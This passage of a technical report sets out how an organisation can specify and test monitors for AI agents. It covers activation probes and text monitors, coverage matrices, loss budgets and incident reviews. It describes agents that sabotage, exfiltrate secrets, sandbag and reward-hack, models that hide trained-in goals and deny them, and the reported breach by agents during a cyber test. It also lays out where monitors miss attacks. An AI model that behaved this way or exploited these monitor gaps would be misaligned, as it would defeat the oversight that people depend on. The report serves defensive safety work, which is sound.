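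In the first set, SHADE-Arena, an agent receives an ordinary task and, in half the sessions, also an instruction to carry out a hidden side task. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to repay friends after a holiday, and the side task is to schedule a payment of 5,000 to another account. The researchers used 14 scenarios, with 25 honest and 25 sabotage sessions in each. The second set, BashArena, has 628 system-administration and programming tasks. The agent does each task once honestly and once with each of four side tasks: giving an account full administrator rights, disabling the firewall, downloading malware, and sending secrets to an outside server.

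On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the best text monitor that saw only the agent's actions. On BashArena, the figures were 98.0% and 97.6%. Recall at a low false-positive rate differed much more. At 1% false positives on the same BashArena steps, the probe flagged 73% of harmful steps and the text monitor flagged 35%.

The next table shows the SHADE-Arena results for three large open-weight models, using the best probe for each at a 1% false positive rate. Both rates are per step, and every step from the first sabotage action onwards is labelled harmful.

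| Agent | Recall at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | 83.3% | 93.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 75.5% | 89.2% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | 63.7% | 78.9% |

Text monitors sometimes did at least as well as the probe. On Kimi K3's sessions, one built on OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol flagged 65.1% of harmful steps at about the same false-positive rate as the probe.

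The illustrative organisation requires 95% recall for sabotage, measured over whole attempts rather than individual steps. The Qwen sabotage sessions averaged about 14 harmful steps each. The probe would catch nearly every attempt at some step if its misses were independent, but it would miss 27% of attempts if they coincided completely. A planted fault does harm only after the merge, so an alarm at any of the 14 steps could be early enough. The probe might therefore meet the requirement, but the organisation would have to measure recall by attempt to find out.

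The probe would not meet the false-alarm limit. In sessions of 20 steps, a 1% false-alarm rate per step would flag between 100 and about 1,820 harmless sessions a day, depending on how much the false alarms cluster. Even the lower figure is twice what the reviewers can handle. The probe could still serve as the first stage, followed by an automated reviewer. Used alone, it would need a stricter threshold, which would lower its recall.

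The researchers set each threshold on the same sessions they used to measure recall, so the false-positive rate is 1% by construction and could be higher on new sessions. The 350 sabotage sessions per model covered only 14 scenarios, with 25 sessions each. If the monitor always caught either all or none of a scenario's sessions, a perfect result would show only that recall was at least 81%.

The labels are also imperfect. A language model labeled each step as sabotage or not after seeing only that step. When the researchers also gave it the agent's reasoning, its labels matched the originals on 97.3% of SHADE-Arena steps. This 2.7% disagreement hardly matters when a probe catches 73%, but it could make it hard to distinguish a monitor that misses 2.5% from one that misses 5%.

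Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in realistic deployments, and BashArena contains examples of honest work that could trigger them. In 610 of its 628 tasks, the agent has to add a database server to the firewall's list of permitted addresses before it can do its job. Some honest agents also switched the firewall off while debugging and later restored it. Judging whether such a step is sabotage requires knowing the task, so the illustrative organisation should include in its tests many harmless sessions in which the agent has a good reason for doing something that looks alarming.

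Hidden goals were harder to detect. The researchers tested the probe on eight versions of a smaller model, each trained to pursue a secret goal and deny having it. The probe's median AUROC was 90.8%, but at a 2% false-positive rate it caught a median of only 40% of the false denials. A much simpler method, which asks the model whether it responded truthfully and compares the probabilities of "Yes" and "No", caught 39%. A team that suspects a trained-in goal should include this method as a baseline, since it needs no training data.

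### Sandbagging: little evidence at the required scale

The evidence on sandbagging is much thinner. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, a 2025 UK AISI study, one team trained several models, some of which underperformed in certain conditions. A second team tried to tell these from the honest models but could not do so reliably.

In Hollinsworth and colleagues' study, one of the eight hidden-goal models was a mathematics sandbagger that gave wrong answers in English and correct ones in Spanish. The probe did worst on this model's denials. However, the test concerned what the model said about its goal, so it doesn't show whether a probe could detect a deliberately wrong answer as the model gives it.

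Another of their experiments comes closer to that. They asked a model the same multiple-choice question ten times and kept the question only if the model gave the same answer every time. They then added a hint that pointed to a different answer, and kept the cases in which the model switched without mentioning the hint. On Qwen models with at least 9 billion parameters, both a probe and the comparison of "Yes" and "No" could tell the switched answers from honest ones almost perfectly.

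This is encouraging for the requirement to detect deliberate underperformance, but the follow-up question mentioned the answer key that the hint came from. In a real capability test, the testers don't know what might be leading the model to hold back, so they can't mention it. A model that switches to an answer it has been offered may also differ internally from one that is trying to look weak.

Probes may do worse when the text contains no evidence of the behaviour they are meant to detect. Boxo, Neelappa and Raval (2026), in *Linear probes rely on textual evidence*, tested probes in three settings, including sandbagging, and found that removing such evidence lowered AUROC by 10 to 30 points. If engineers produce sandbagging by telling the agent to underperform, the probe may only detect the instruction. The test should therefore also include a model trained to underperform, with no such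 instruction in its context.

That makes it hard to collect a large enough sample. The requirement applies to whole capability tests, because managers base one decision on each, and showing 90% recall takes 29 independent cases. Running one sandbagging model on 29 similar tests would mostly show that the probe works on that model. The organisation would need many models that had learned to hold back in different ways, which few organisations could produce. The organisation will probably have to record the sandbagging recall as unverified and rely on elicitation, which is easier to test.

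### Exfiltration: one call's warning

Raghav's experiment, in which one agent presses another to reveal a secret, comes closest to testing the first exfiltration duty. The probe caught 31 of the main model's 38 leaks in the test, or 82%. With so few leaks, the true recall could be anywhere from about 66% to 92%, all below the 97.5% target.

When an agent was under pressure but never leaked, the probe flagged 5.5% of its calls (requests to the model that end in a reply or a command). Only 24% of all flagged calls were leaks. An overseer who reviewed single calls might accept this many false alarms, but one who stopped the agent at any flag would have halted 59% of the episodes in which it never leaked. If false alarms had occurred independently at 5% per call, they would have halted about 69% of those episodes, so the actual false alarms clustered only slightly.

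Raghav also tried a threshold strict enough to halt only about one in 20 of these harmless episodes, and the share of leaking episodes caught fell to 26%. The illustrative limit of one session in 200 is ten times stricter, although most sessions it applies to would involve no pressure to leak and might produce fewer false alarms.

Raghav chose that strict threshold on the test episodes to show the trade-off. A threshold chosen on the training episodes, with the same target of one in 20, flagged 29% of harmless test episodes. A probe tends to separate its training cases unusually well, so a threshold set on them is too low for new cases. An organisation should discard any result obtained this way.

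The experiment also bears on the deadline. On development data, the probe's AUROC was 0.96 for predicting a leak in the current call, 0.75 for the next call, and 0.53, barely better than guessing, for a leak at some point in the episode. The warning therefore comes early enough to hold a command automatically but too late for a person to step in first. If this is true of other agents, the duty's response has to be an automatic hold.

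Permitted disclosures would be a common source of false alarms. When the agent shared the secret immediately after reading it, the probe flagged at least 97% of disclosures, whether or not the rules allowed them. When the agent shared it later, the probe flagged 61% of forbidden disclosures and 33% of permitted ones. The illustrative agent sends files to approved destinations every day, so the organisation has to test the monitor on those transfers too.

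All the leaks were exact copies of a known string, which an ordinary output filter could also catch. The loss budget depends most on recall for attempts that the other safeguards fail to stop, which this experiment didn't measure. On a second model, the probe caught 14 of 26 leaking calls while flagging 2.4% of calls in episodes without a leak. Raghav had committed the threshold and the success criterion to the project's repository before collecting those episodes. This is good practice for any team that will be tempted to adjust a threshold after seeing the results.

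### Reward hacking as a source of natural cases

Most of the duties concern behaviour too rare to observe without staging it, but reward hacking is an exception. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of runs when it tested three leading open-weight models on three common agent benchmarks. Some models reasoned about hidden tests, and some copied solutions from memory after being told to solve the problem themselves.

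The company derived the direction its probes use from simple, artificial code examples. To check what the direction represented, the researchers looked for the internet text that activated it most strongly. One passage was about manufacturers who design computers to do well in speed tests rather than to be fast in normal use. The passage contains no code, so the direction seems to represent something like gaming a measure.

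This affects two of the illustrative duties, those on altering a test and reporting a false result. If half of all runs contain reward hacking, 238 runs will provide about 119 unstaged harmful cases. If 96% do, harmless cases become scarce, and finding the 598 needed to certify a false-alarm limit of 0.5% would take nearly 15,000 runs. Reward hacking may be much more common in benchmarks than in everyday coding, so the organisation should measure its own rate.

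### What deployed misuse probes add

Anthropic and Google DeepMind already rely on probes in their public services. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*, these systems are ready for production use against jailbreaks, prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The evidence on their false alarms comes from real traffic, so it is better than any available for sabotage monitors. Anthropic's 0.05% flag rate is a tenth of the illustrative limit.

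The recall evidence is harder to apply when an organisation is worried about its own agent. Testers can write as many harmful requests as they like, and a reviewer can usually see that a request for attack code is harmful, so the Google DeepMind team could measure separate miss rates for short and very long prompts. That organisation has no comparable supply of harmful cases, and it can't determine what the agent intended by reading the prompt. It can also test each session length separately, but it can learn little from the team's recall figures.

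### When the agent misbehaves because someone told it to

In most of these tests, the agent misbehaved because of an instruction or persistent pressure. A probe might detect the instruction and miss the same behaviour when it arises spontaneously. BashArena's sabotage prompts cast the agent as a penetration tester, someone who attacks systems with permission. Qwen's agent used phrases such as "side task" or "penetration test" in its visible text or commands in 125 to 423 of the 628 sessions, depending on the side task, while Kimi K3's agent did so in only 8 to 24. An agent that sabotages on its own initiative might never represent its actions as a side task or a penetration test.

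*Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action* reports on a probe that separated a specially trained version of a coding model from the original with a perfect AUROC, but raised no alarm in any of the 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe course of action. If those cases were independent, the probe's true recall is almost certainly below 1%. Probes on another model identified the subject of a prompt almost perfectly, but the best predictor of what the model would do next reached an AUROC of only 0.801.

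Hollinsworth and colleagues' results are less open to this objection than they might seem. Their harmless examples included every step that an instructed agent took before it began the side task, and these made up 35% of the harmless steps for Qwen. A probe that reacted only to the instruction would have flagged many of these steps, so it could not have caught 73% of harmful steps with a false-positive rate of 1%. Raghav similarly controlled for the situation by comparing each leaking call only with calls from the same scenario and round of pressure.

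The illustrative organisation should do the same, with a harmless test set that includes sessions in which the agent received the instruction but hasn't yet acted on it, and sessions in which it refused. It should also report recall separately for instructed attempts, models trained to misbehave, and replayed incidents. A pooled figure would hide the problem with a monitor that catches 98% of instructed attempts but only three out of ten replayed incidents.

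### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness can distort results, for example when a model behaves well because it suspects a test. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* describes an evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which the model showed 0% misaligned behaviour. When researchers subtracted a direction for evaluation awareness from its activations, the figure rose to 8%. An organisation that estimates a model's attempt rate from tests could therefore underestimate it and set the required recall too low.

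The second distortion affects recall, even when the agent follows an instruction to misbehave. Suppose all the harmful examples are staged and all the harmless ones come from real work. A probe can then score well by detecting that a session is staged. It would pass the test but miss real attempts in deployment, because they don't look staged. Devbunova's probe made this kind of error when it classified an exam format as a test.

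The organisation can check whether the probe is reacting to the staging by staging harmless sessions in the same environment as the harmful ones. If the probe flags 0.5% of real harmless sessions and 6% of staged ones, some of its apparent recall probably comes from the staging. To fix this, the organisation can train the probe on staged harmless sessions and make all the staged sessions more realistic, with real tasks, ordinary file names and the usual clutter. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists deployment simulation among the company's methods, alongside fixed tests, monitoring and adversarial audits.

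Suppressing evaluation awareness is less suitable for testing a probe than for testing behaviour, because subtracting a direction changes the activations that the probe reads. A change in the probe's score could therefore come from the subtraction alone.

### What should trigger a new test

A new model needs a new probe, and the recipe that worked on the old model may work much less well on the new one. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained the same four probe designs on the same data for nine models. At a 1% false positive rate, one design flagged 73.0% of harmful SHADE-Arena steps on Qwen3.5-397B, 64.5% on Kimi K3 and only 29.1% on Nemotron-3 Ultra. A simpler linear design was the best of the four on Nemotron-3 Ultra, at 45.6%, and the worst on Kimi K3, at 16.4%. After a model upgrade, the organisation should therefore compare several designs again and repeat the whole recall test.

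A change in the surrounding software can break a probe even if the model stays the same. By default, the chat software for the Nemotron-3 models removes the agent's earlier reasoning from the context. Leaving the reasoning in lowered every probe's AUROC on the smallest model by 0.13 to 0.17, in some cases to no better than chance, but changed it by less than 0.02 on the largest model. Changing this setting is not a model update, so a rule that required retesting only after model updates would not cover it.

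The triggers below are for the illustrative deployment.

| Trigger | What to repeat |
| --- | --- |
| New model weights, including further training of the current model | Train new probes, reset the threshold and repeat every recall test |
| A change to the system prompt, the tools or what stays in the context | Reset the threshold and repeat every recall test |
| A new kind of task, or sessions much longer than before | Test recall and false alarms for that class |
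| A new model or prompt in the automated reviewer | Test the recall of the whole chain |
| A lasting change in the number of alarms | Find the cause, then repeat the tests it affects |
| A confirmed miss | Add the case to the replays and test its class again with new cases |

Each full test of the first exfiltration duty takes at least 119 attempts per class, so the organisation should automate the staging. When the model changes, the organisation can reuse the scenarios but not the recorded sessions, because the new model will act differently and produce different activations. If engineers adjust the probe after every failure and rerun the same 119 attempts, it will eventually pass because they have fitted it to those cases. The organisation should therefore hold some scenarios back from the engineers and replace them regularly.

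Between full tests, a small daily check can catch a sudden failure. Suppose the organisation stages ten attempts each morning and investigates whenever the monitor misses two or more. It would investigate on about one day in 40 if recall were still 97.5%, but on 85% of days if recall had fallen to 70%, so it would probably detect a fall that large on the first morning. A fall from 97.5% to 95% would be too small to detect reliably with ten attempts, and only the full test could detect it.

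## Finding and recording the gaps in coverage

Even if the exfiltration probe in the illustrative deployment passes its recall test, the organisation could still lose code ten times as often as it planned. The test covers only sessions that reach the probe, kinds of attempt that somebody thought to stage, and alarms that people were expecting. The table groups the remaining gaps by where they arise and gives invented examples.

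| Gap | Example | How to find it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Traffic gap: no monitor sees the session | The agent also runs overnight jobs on a server without the probe | Compare the server's log of steps with the monitor's log of scores |
| Scenario gap: no detector exists for the behaviour | One detector covers sending files, but none covers giving an outside account access | Set every loss scenario against every monitor |
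| Recall gap: the detector misses too many cases | The probe catches 88% of planted faults, and the requirement is 95% | Stage attempts |
| Response gap: the alarm comes too late, or nobody acts on it | A correct alarm waits in a queue until morning | Run unannounced drills and time them |

Better training data for the probe would close only the recall gap. The team that runs the servers has to close a traffic gap, and whoever answers alarms has to close a response gap. Carlucci and colleagues showed that a response gap can occur without any component failing. If an organisation records only "recall: 97.5%", neither team can tell from the record what to fix.

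### The Hugging Face breach as a traffic gap

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is the clearest public example of a traffic gap. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had long monitored its models' written reasoning, but had focused on internal coding use rather than research workloads. The agents that broke in were taking a cybersecurity test, which is a research workload. OpenAI had also switched off the classifiers that block dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full ability. The models ran without the system prompts and the automatic review of risky actions that OpenAI uses in its products.

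The unmonitored traffic was therefore not a random sample. It included highly capable models working on hacking tasks with several safeguards removed, which is where an analyst would expect trouble first. A company-wide coverage figure could have been high even though these runs were unmonitored.

OpenAI makes three claims about what its safeguards would have caught. The best known, already mentioned, is that its current monitor of written reasoning would have given more than a day's warning. In preliminary experiments, the company also found that automatic review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each transcript tested. Finally, it reports that the blocking classifiers would have flagged the models' output in this test as unsafe.

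The claim about the classifiers is the least informative. The test requires models to exploit software, so the classifiers would presumably also have flagged runs in which nothing went wrong. The other two claims are more useful, but OpenAI made both checks after it knew what had happened, and it doesn't give a false-alarm rate for either. None of the three concerns activations. The case is good evidence for monitoring research traffic, but it isn't evidence for or against probes because, as Henry points out, the public reports contain no sign that anyone read the main model's internals during the incident.

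More monitoring might not have prevented the breach, because there was also a gap in how staff responded to alerts. On 27 June, two weeks before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems, a conventional security tool raised an alert about an earlier run of the same test. Staff investigated, traced the activity to the test, and advised that the run didn't have to stop. They might have responded the same way to an alert from a reasoning monitor. The alert that led OpenAI to stop the test came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

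OpenAI is now trying to close both gaps. It aims to monitor written reasoning in every workload where a model is connected to tools, and to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing. For the most severe alerts, the teams then have the 30 minutes described earlier to show that the flag is false, so an activity could continue for up to an hour before anyone is expected to pause it. The company is also writing down which behaviours require escalation and who can pause or isolate a system. Perhaps most usefully, it is building a way to end an evaluation automatically if nobody answers the page, so that a missed alert would stop the test instead of allowing a breach.

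### Measuring how much traffic reaches a monitor

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise at OpenAI by one employee each of METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations. One of the exercise's main aims was to measure the traffic gap by estimating what fraction of the agents' work was monitored. The findings apply to the system as it stood on and before 21 July, when OpenAI was already changing it.

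Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026) gives the figures. Between 75% and 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's stronger models through one of its interfaces was eligible for monitoring, meaning that OpenAI intended it to reach a monitor. Among internal coding agents, 99.2% of that traffic was eligible. However, roughly 10% of the eligible coding traffic probably went unmonitored between May and July, because of a problem that OpenAI's staff had already identified and that they fixed during the exercise. Multiplying the two figures gives

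0.992 × 0.90 ≈ 89%

In March, OpenAI had put the share of coding-agent traffic outside its monitor's coverage at under 0.1%. The outside estimates cover a different period and may use different definitions, but comparing them with OpenAI's figure shows how much of the traffic a company means to monitor can go unmonitored. The outside estimates could be too high or too low, partly because OpenAI hadn't logged the necessary data. They also leave out a research service whose size METR couldn't determine, so nobody outside the company has a figure for all of its agents.

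The illustrative organisation can avoid this uncertainty by keeping two logs. The servers that run the agent record each step, about 200,000 a day, and the monitor records each score. If the monitor's log holds only 180,000 entries for a day, about 10% of steps went unscored. The organisation should match the logs step by step, because duplicate scores for some steps could hide missing scores for others.

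The organisation should then sort the unscored steps by server, model version and type of task. If they are scattered at random, every attempt has the same small chance of being missed. If they include every step from overnight jobs, the monitor has zero recall on those jobs. Neither log will include a server that nobody has listed, so the organisation should also check its server list against its computing bills.

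### A matrix of duties and monitors

The organisation can find scenario gaps and recall gaps by drawing up a matrix with a row for each detection duty and a column for each monitor or other safeguard. Each cell contains "none" if nothing covers the duty, "assigned" if the safeguard is meant to cover it but hasn't been tested, or, if it has been tested, the number of staged attempts it caught. All the counts below are invented.

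| Duty: detect that the agent… | Required recall | Activation probe | Text monitor | Other safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prepares to send repository contents outside | 97.5% | 119 of 119 | 101 of 119 | Network filter, 107 of 119 |
| Prepares to give an outside account access | 99.5% | 294 of 300 | Assigned | Approval of new accounts, assigned |
| Shows either behaviour in a second session | Not yet set | Assigned | None | Network traffic alarm, assigned |
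| Knowingly writes faulty code | 95% | 52 of 59 | 45 of 59 | Tests and code review, 30 of 59 |
| Prepares to destroy data without reason | Not yet set | Assigned | 47 of 59 | None |
| Knowingly reports a false result | Not yet set | Assigned | Assigned | None |
| Deliberately underperforms in a test | 90% | Assigned | None | Elicitation, 3 of 4 |
| Alters a test that will judge it or its successor | Not yet set | None | Assigned | File comparison, 59 of 59 |

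The organisation has filled 19 of the 24 cells but tested only ten. The rows on a second session and on false results contain four filled cells, none of them tested, so the organisation has no evidence that it would detect either behaviour. Only the first duty has a safeguard that has passed its recall test. The probe for access changes detects 98% of attempts, which is still a recall gap because it misses four times as many as the requirement allows.

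An assigned cell in the matrix records only that a probe is meant to cover a threat. The probe may read every step of a session in which the agent falsifies a result and still give it a low score, and the cell would have the same tick whether the probe's recall was 95% or 5%. An empty cell at least shows clearly that there is work to do.

The result in a tested cell depends on where its test cases came from. The UK institute's red team tested one text monitor on fake attacks generated in different ways, each called an "attack policy". AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that the monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful attacks, depending on the policy. At those rates, the illustrative organisation could expect between 0.004 and 0.46 losses a year. With the same monitor, it could therefore be well within its budget of 0.05 or at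 about nine times that figure.

The 119 caught attempts in the first cell would be weak evidence if one engineer had written them all in the same style. The organisation should generate attempts using several methods, record the result for each method, and judge the monitor by its worst result. This only partly addresses the problem. AISI considers it an unsolved problem to show that synthetic attacks are representative of harmful activity in real use.

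Each tested cell should also record the model version and the date. Several safeguards can miss the same attempt, so the team should test a whole row by running one set of attempts against all its safeguards together and counting how many get through.

### From an attempt to a loss

The matrix doesn't show traffic gaps or response gaps, because engineers stage their attempts where the monitor runs and somebody is usually waiting for the alarm. To include them, the organisation has to follow an attempt through the whole chain. Suppose that 90% of the traffic reaches the probe, the probe flags 97.5% of the attempts it sees, reviewers escalate 95% of those as real, and the response comes in time for 90% of the escalated ones. The chance of stopping an attempt is then

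0.90 × 0.975 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 75%

If there are 20 attempts a year and the other safeguards fail on 10% of them, expected losses are 20 × 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.5 a year. This is ten times the loss budget, even though the probe meets its requirement exactly. The next table shows what happens to the 20 attempts.

| Outcome | Attempts a year | Expected losses a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No monitor sees the attempt | 2.0 | 0.20 |
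| The probe misses it | 0.45 | 0.045 |
| A reviewer dismisses the alarm | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| The response comes too late | 1.67 | 0.167 |
| The organisation stops the attempt | 15.0 | 0 |

The probe's misses account for only 9% of the losses, so a perfect probe would reduce expected losses from 0.5 to 0.46. Connecting the remaining 10% of traffic to the existing probe would reduce them to 0.33. Expected losses from the unmonitored traffic alone are four times the annual budget.

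The calculation also shows that the original 97.5% requirement assigned the entire budget to the probe's misses, leaving nothing for unmonitored sessions, dismissed alarms or late responses. A team that expects these other failures should reserve part of the budget for them from the start.

Each percentage must apply to the attempts that passed through the previous link. The 95%, for example, has to be the share of flagged attempts that reviewers escalate, not their accuracy on an easy training set. The first link needs particular care because the monitored 90% of traffic may not contain 90% of the attempts. If the unmonitored 10% contained 30% of the attempts, the organisation would stop only 58% of all attempts and could expect 0.83 losses a year.

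An end-to-end drill can measure the last three links at once. The organisation stages an attempt on an ordinary working day, without telling the reviewers, and records whether the command ran. It should also run drills at night and on weekends, when delays are most likely. A drill in a monitored session provides no information about unmonitored sessions, so the organisation still needs to compare its logs.

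### What companies should publish

*Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), examines how well outsiders could do this calculation for real companies. In offline monitoring, a monitor reads transcripts after the agent has acted, and people review what it flags. OpenAI and Anthropic test their monitors by constructing transcripts of harmful behaviour, called synthetic attacks, and checking whether the monitors flag them. As far as the researchers knew, no other company had published anything about its offline monitoring.

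They concluded that outsiders can't judge how effective either company's system is. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks, but later filters can discard flagged transcripts, and the company doesn't report how many reach a person. Outsiders can learn little from the OpenAI result mentioned earlier, on interactions that employees had reported, if employees notice only obvious cases. In the chain above, Anthropic's figure covers part of the second link, and OpenAI's covers that link only for the attempts that are easiest to see.

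GovAI makes five recommendations, and the first four correspond closely to the links in the chain.

| Recommendation | Figure in the illustrative deployment |
| --- | --- |
| Report the share of model outputs that are monitored, for each type of deployment | 90% overall |
| Report the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring pipeline sends to human review | 97.5% |
| Report the share of those that reviewers escalate | 95% |
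| Report the time between an attack and its detection | Soon enough in 90% of cases |
| Make synthetic attacks similar to hypothetical real ones | No single figure |

If a company followed the first three recommendations, a reader could multiply the results to estimate how often it would detect an attack. The first recommendation's split by deployment type is valuable because an overall average could have hidden the research workloads at OpenAI. The fourth is useful only if the reader also knows the deadline, since an hour's delay may be fine for a planted fault but far too long for a theft.

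The fifth is the hardest to follow, given the gap between 0.2% and 23% in AISI's experiment. Until a good test of realism exists, a company could at least publish how it generated its attacks and report the results separately for each method. It could also report them by type of harm, for the same reason that a recall requirement needs a figure for each class.

### Claims for outside evaluators

Publishing figures helps only if somebody can check them. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on procedures that an outside tester with access only to the model can't see, such as whether monitors cover every deployment and how the company responds to an alarm.

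Apollo Research's alternative is to place evaluators inside the company. Under its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or falsify them. In November 2026, monika_j and Hobbhahn proposed six such claims for monitoring. These include two mentioned earlier, that monitors run in all internal deployments and that they would detect a rogue deployment. Another is that the monitors themselves are trusted.

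A traffic gap would make the claim that the monitor runs everywhere false, and a scenario gap or a recall gap would undermine the claim about detection. The coverage matrix does not record whether the monitor can be trusted, but this matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the agent and its monitor come from the same family, they could share a flaw. A linear probe is easier to trust because a weighted sum has no goals. But in a layered system the probe passes its alarms to a reviewer, usually a language model, and the organisation has to justify its trust in that model separately.

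monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out containment, such as sandboxes and blocking. They want to know whether people would notice an incident and disclose it appropriately. The illustrative organisation relies on an automatic hold to prevent theft, so it would need a further claim that the hold works before the command runs. An evaluator could falsify that claim with a single staged attempt.

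Evaluators are now trying this approach. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research announced that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months, examining training, evaluations and internal use. OpenAI agreed to let them publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work. Readers need those details to interpret a clean result, because "we found no gap in the services we could see" is a weaker claim than "we found no gap". The difference can be large, as the METR exercise shows with its research service of unknown size.

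### Scenarios nobody listed

A matrix can't contain a row for a scenario that nobody has thought of. Two analysts at the illustrative organisation earlier produced a merged list of 32 loss scenarios, and the overlap between their lists suggested that about eight more were missing. The organisation now needs ways to find the missing scenarios.

A library of known failures is a good place to start looking for gaps. *A scalable monitoring research agenda* (Apollo Research, 2026) reports that Apollo has collected more than 40 detailed descriptions of how coding agents fail. Some come from real incidents, and others are theoretical concerns such as scheming. Apollo inserts these failures into real coding sessions to produce training and test data for monitors, so each entry can supply both a new row for a coverage matrix and cases for testing it.

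The illustrative organisation could mark each entry in such a library as covered by an existing duty, needing a new one, or irrelevant. Suppose 28 entries apply to its agent, and its own list of 32 scenarios already includes 21 of them. By the same reasoning as before, the estimated total is 32 × 28 ÷ 21, or about 43. The combined list has 39, so about four are probably still missing. This is probably an underestimate, because the analysts and the library's compilers will have read about the same incidents, and a scenario that has never happened anywhere may be on neither list.

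Replaying incidents through the monitors can reveal gaps in the threat model as well as test recall. If no monitor raises an alarm, the team should ask which row of the matrix the incident belongs to. If no row fits, the threat model has a gap; otherwise, the monitor has missed a case. The team should check near misses and other companies' incidents in the same way. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. At that rate, even a small team could check each report against its own matrix.

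Some failures appear only once people use a model for real work. OpenAI describes using a reasoning model to find these by reading conversations and looking for signs in the user's reactions that something went wrong, sometimes before the user has realised it. In the illustrative deployment, these signs might include an engineer undoing the agent's last change or repeating an instruction more bluntly. The method's great advantage is that it doesn't require a list of failures, but it works only when the failure affects the user. If the agent fixes the billing software and also silently copies the repository, the engineer has no reason to react to the copying.

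Random review can cover part of that remainder. If people read ten randomly chosen unflagged sessions a day, with no particular failure in mind, they will get through 3,650 a year. They will then have a 97% chance of reading at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in one session in 1,000, though they may not recognise it. They will have almost no chance of reading an example of something that happens 20 times a year.

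### When to reopen the threat model

A retest checks whether a monitor still meets its requirement. Reopening the threat model means asking whether the requirement is still the right one, so it needs its own triggers. For the illustrative deployment, they could be:

- An incident, near miss or published report fits no row of the matrix.
- The agent gains a permission, a tool or a kind of task that the control structure doesn't show.
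- A new model can do something that the team had assumed was beyond the agent.
- Someone removes or weakens a safeguard that compensates for a recorded gap.
- Real alarms in a quarter exceed the number that the assumed attempt rate would produce in a year.
- Six months have passed since the last review.

The fourth trigger is easy to overlook because the safeguard may belong to another team. Network engineers who relax a filter to fix a slow connection probably don't know that the exfiltration probe's recall requirement depends on that filter stopping 90% of attempts. They could learn this from a note in the filter's configuration that lists the requirement and its owner.

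A trigger must also have consequences. The organisation could give the owner ten working days to review the threat model and withhold any new permission from the agent until the review is complete. Without such a rule, the agent might use a new tool for months before anyone reviews the threat model.

### The completed requirement for exfiltration

The organisation can now fill in the first exfiltration requirement. All the entries are illustrative.

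| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Loss budget | At most 0.05 losses of repository contents a year |
| Behaviour | The agent prepares to send contents of the private repository outside the organisation |
| Place | Every step of every session with access to the repository, on every server |
| Deadline | Before the command runs, with an automatic hold |
| Recall | At least 97.5% of attempts in every listed class, with 95% confidence, assuming 20 attempts a year and other safeguards that stop 90% of them |
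| False-alarm limit | At most 0.5% of harmless sessions, or 50 a day, counted where an alarm reaches a person |
| Test population | Attempts staged in several ways, replayed incidents, and harmless sessions that match real ones in length, task and tools, all run on the current model version |
| Exclusions | Access for outside accounts, sabotage and sandbagging, which have their own requirements |
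| Owner | Head of internal security |

A second table records where the system doesn't yet meet the requirement. Before accepting these gaps, the organisation makes three changes. It cuts outside network access for any session that doesn't reach the probe, so that only 1% of attempts in those sessions succeed. It holds every outgoing command until it has a score, which eliminates late responses but stops work whenever the probe is down. It also has a language model reread each alarm that a reviewer wants to dismiss and send doubtful ones to a second reviewer, which raises the share of real alarms escalated from 95% to 99%. The second reviews use part of the same 25 hours of reviewers' time.

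| Accepted gap | Compensating safeguard | Expected losses a year | Owner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% of sessions don't reach the probe | No outside network access in those sessions | 0.02 | Manager of the agent's servers |
| The probe misses up to 2.5% of attempts | Network filter | 0.045 | Head of the monitoring team |
| Reviewers dismiss 1% of real alarms | Network filter | 0.018 | Head of the review team |
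| About four loss scenarios are probably missing from the list | Decoys in the repository and a review every six months | Not estimated | Head of internal security |

Expected losses from the listed gaps come to about 0.083 a year, or one every 12 years. The organisation has cut them to a sixth of their former level without changing the probe. They still exceed the budget of 0.05, so a named director has to accept the excess, with a review date. Halving the network filter's failure rate in monitored sessions would bring the total to about 0.051, which the inputs are too rough to distinguish from the budget.

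The owner of a gap should have the authority to close it, or at least to restrict the agent while the gap remains open. If the head of the monitoring team were listed as the owner of the traffic gap, the gap would probably still be open in a year, because the head of that team can't connect a server that belongs to someone else.

### Using the requirement in a safety case

These tables can form part of a safety case. The main claim would be that the illustrative agent is expected to leak repository contents no more than about once in 12 years. That claim rests on several smaller ones. The comparison of logs supports the coverage figure, the staged attempts support the recall, and the unannounced drills support the figures for escalation and timing. The two analysts' lists and the failure library support the weakest claim, that few scenarios are missing. The assumed 20 attempts a year has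 no direct evidence behind it, so the safety case should state it as an assumption.

Breaking the argument up this way lets a critic challenge one part of it. For example, an evaluator who finds an unlisted server has refuted the coverage figure and can recalculate the losses without having to assess the probe.

Some safety claims need more from a monitor than a loss budget does. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that a developer should be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own or its successors' alignment and controls:

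- Training didn't reward subversion.
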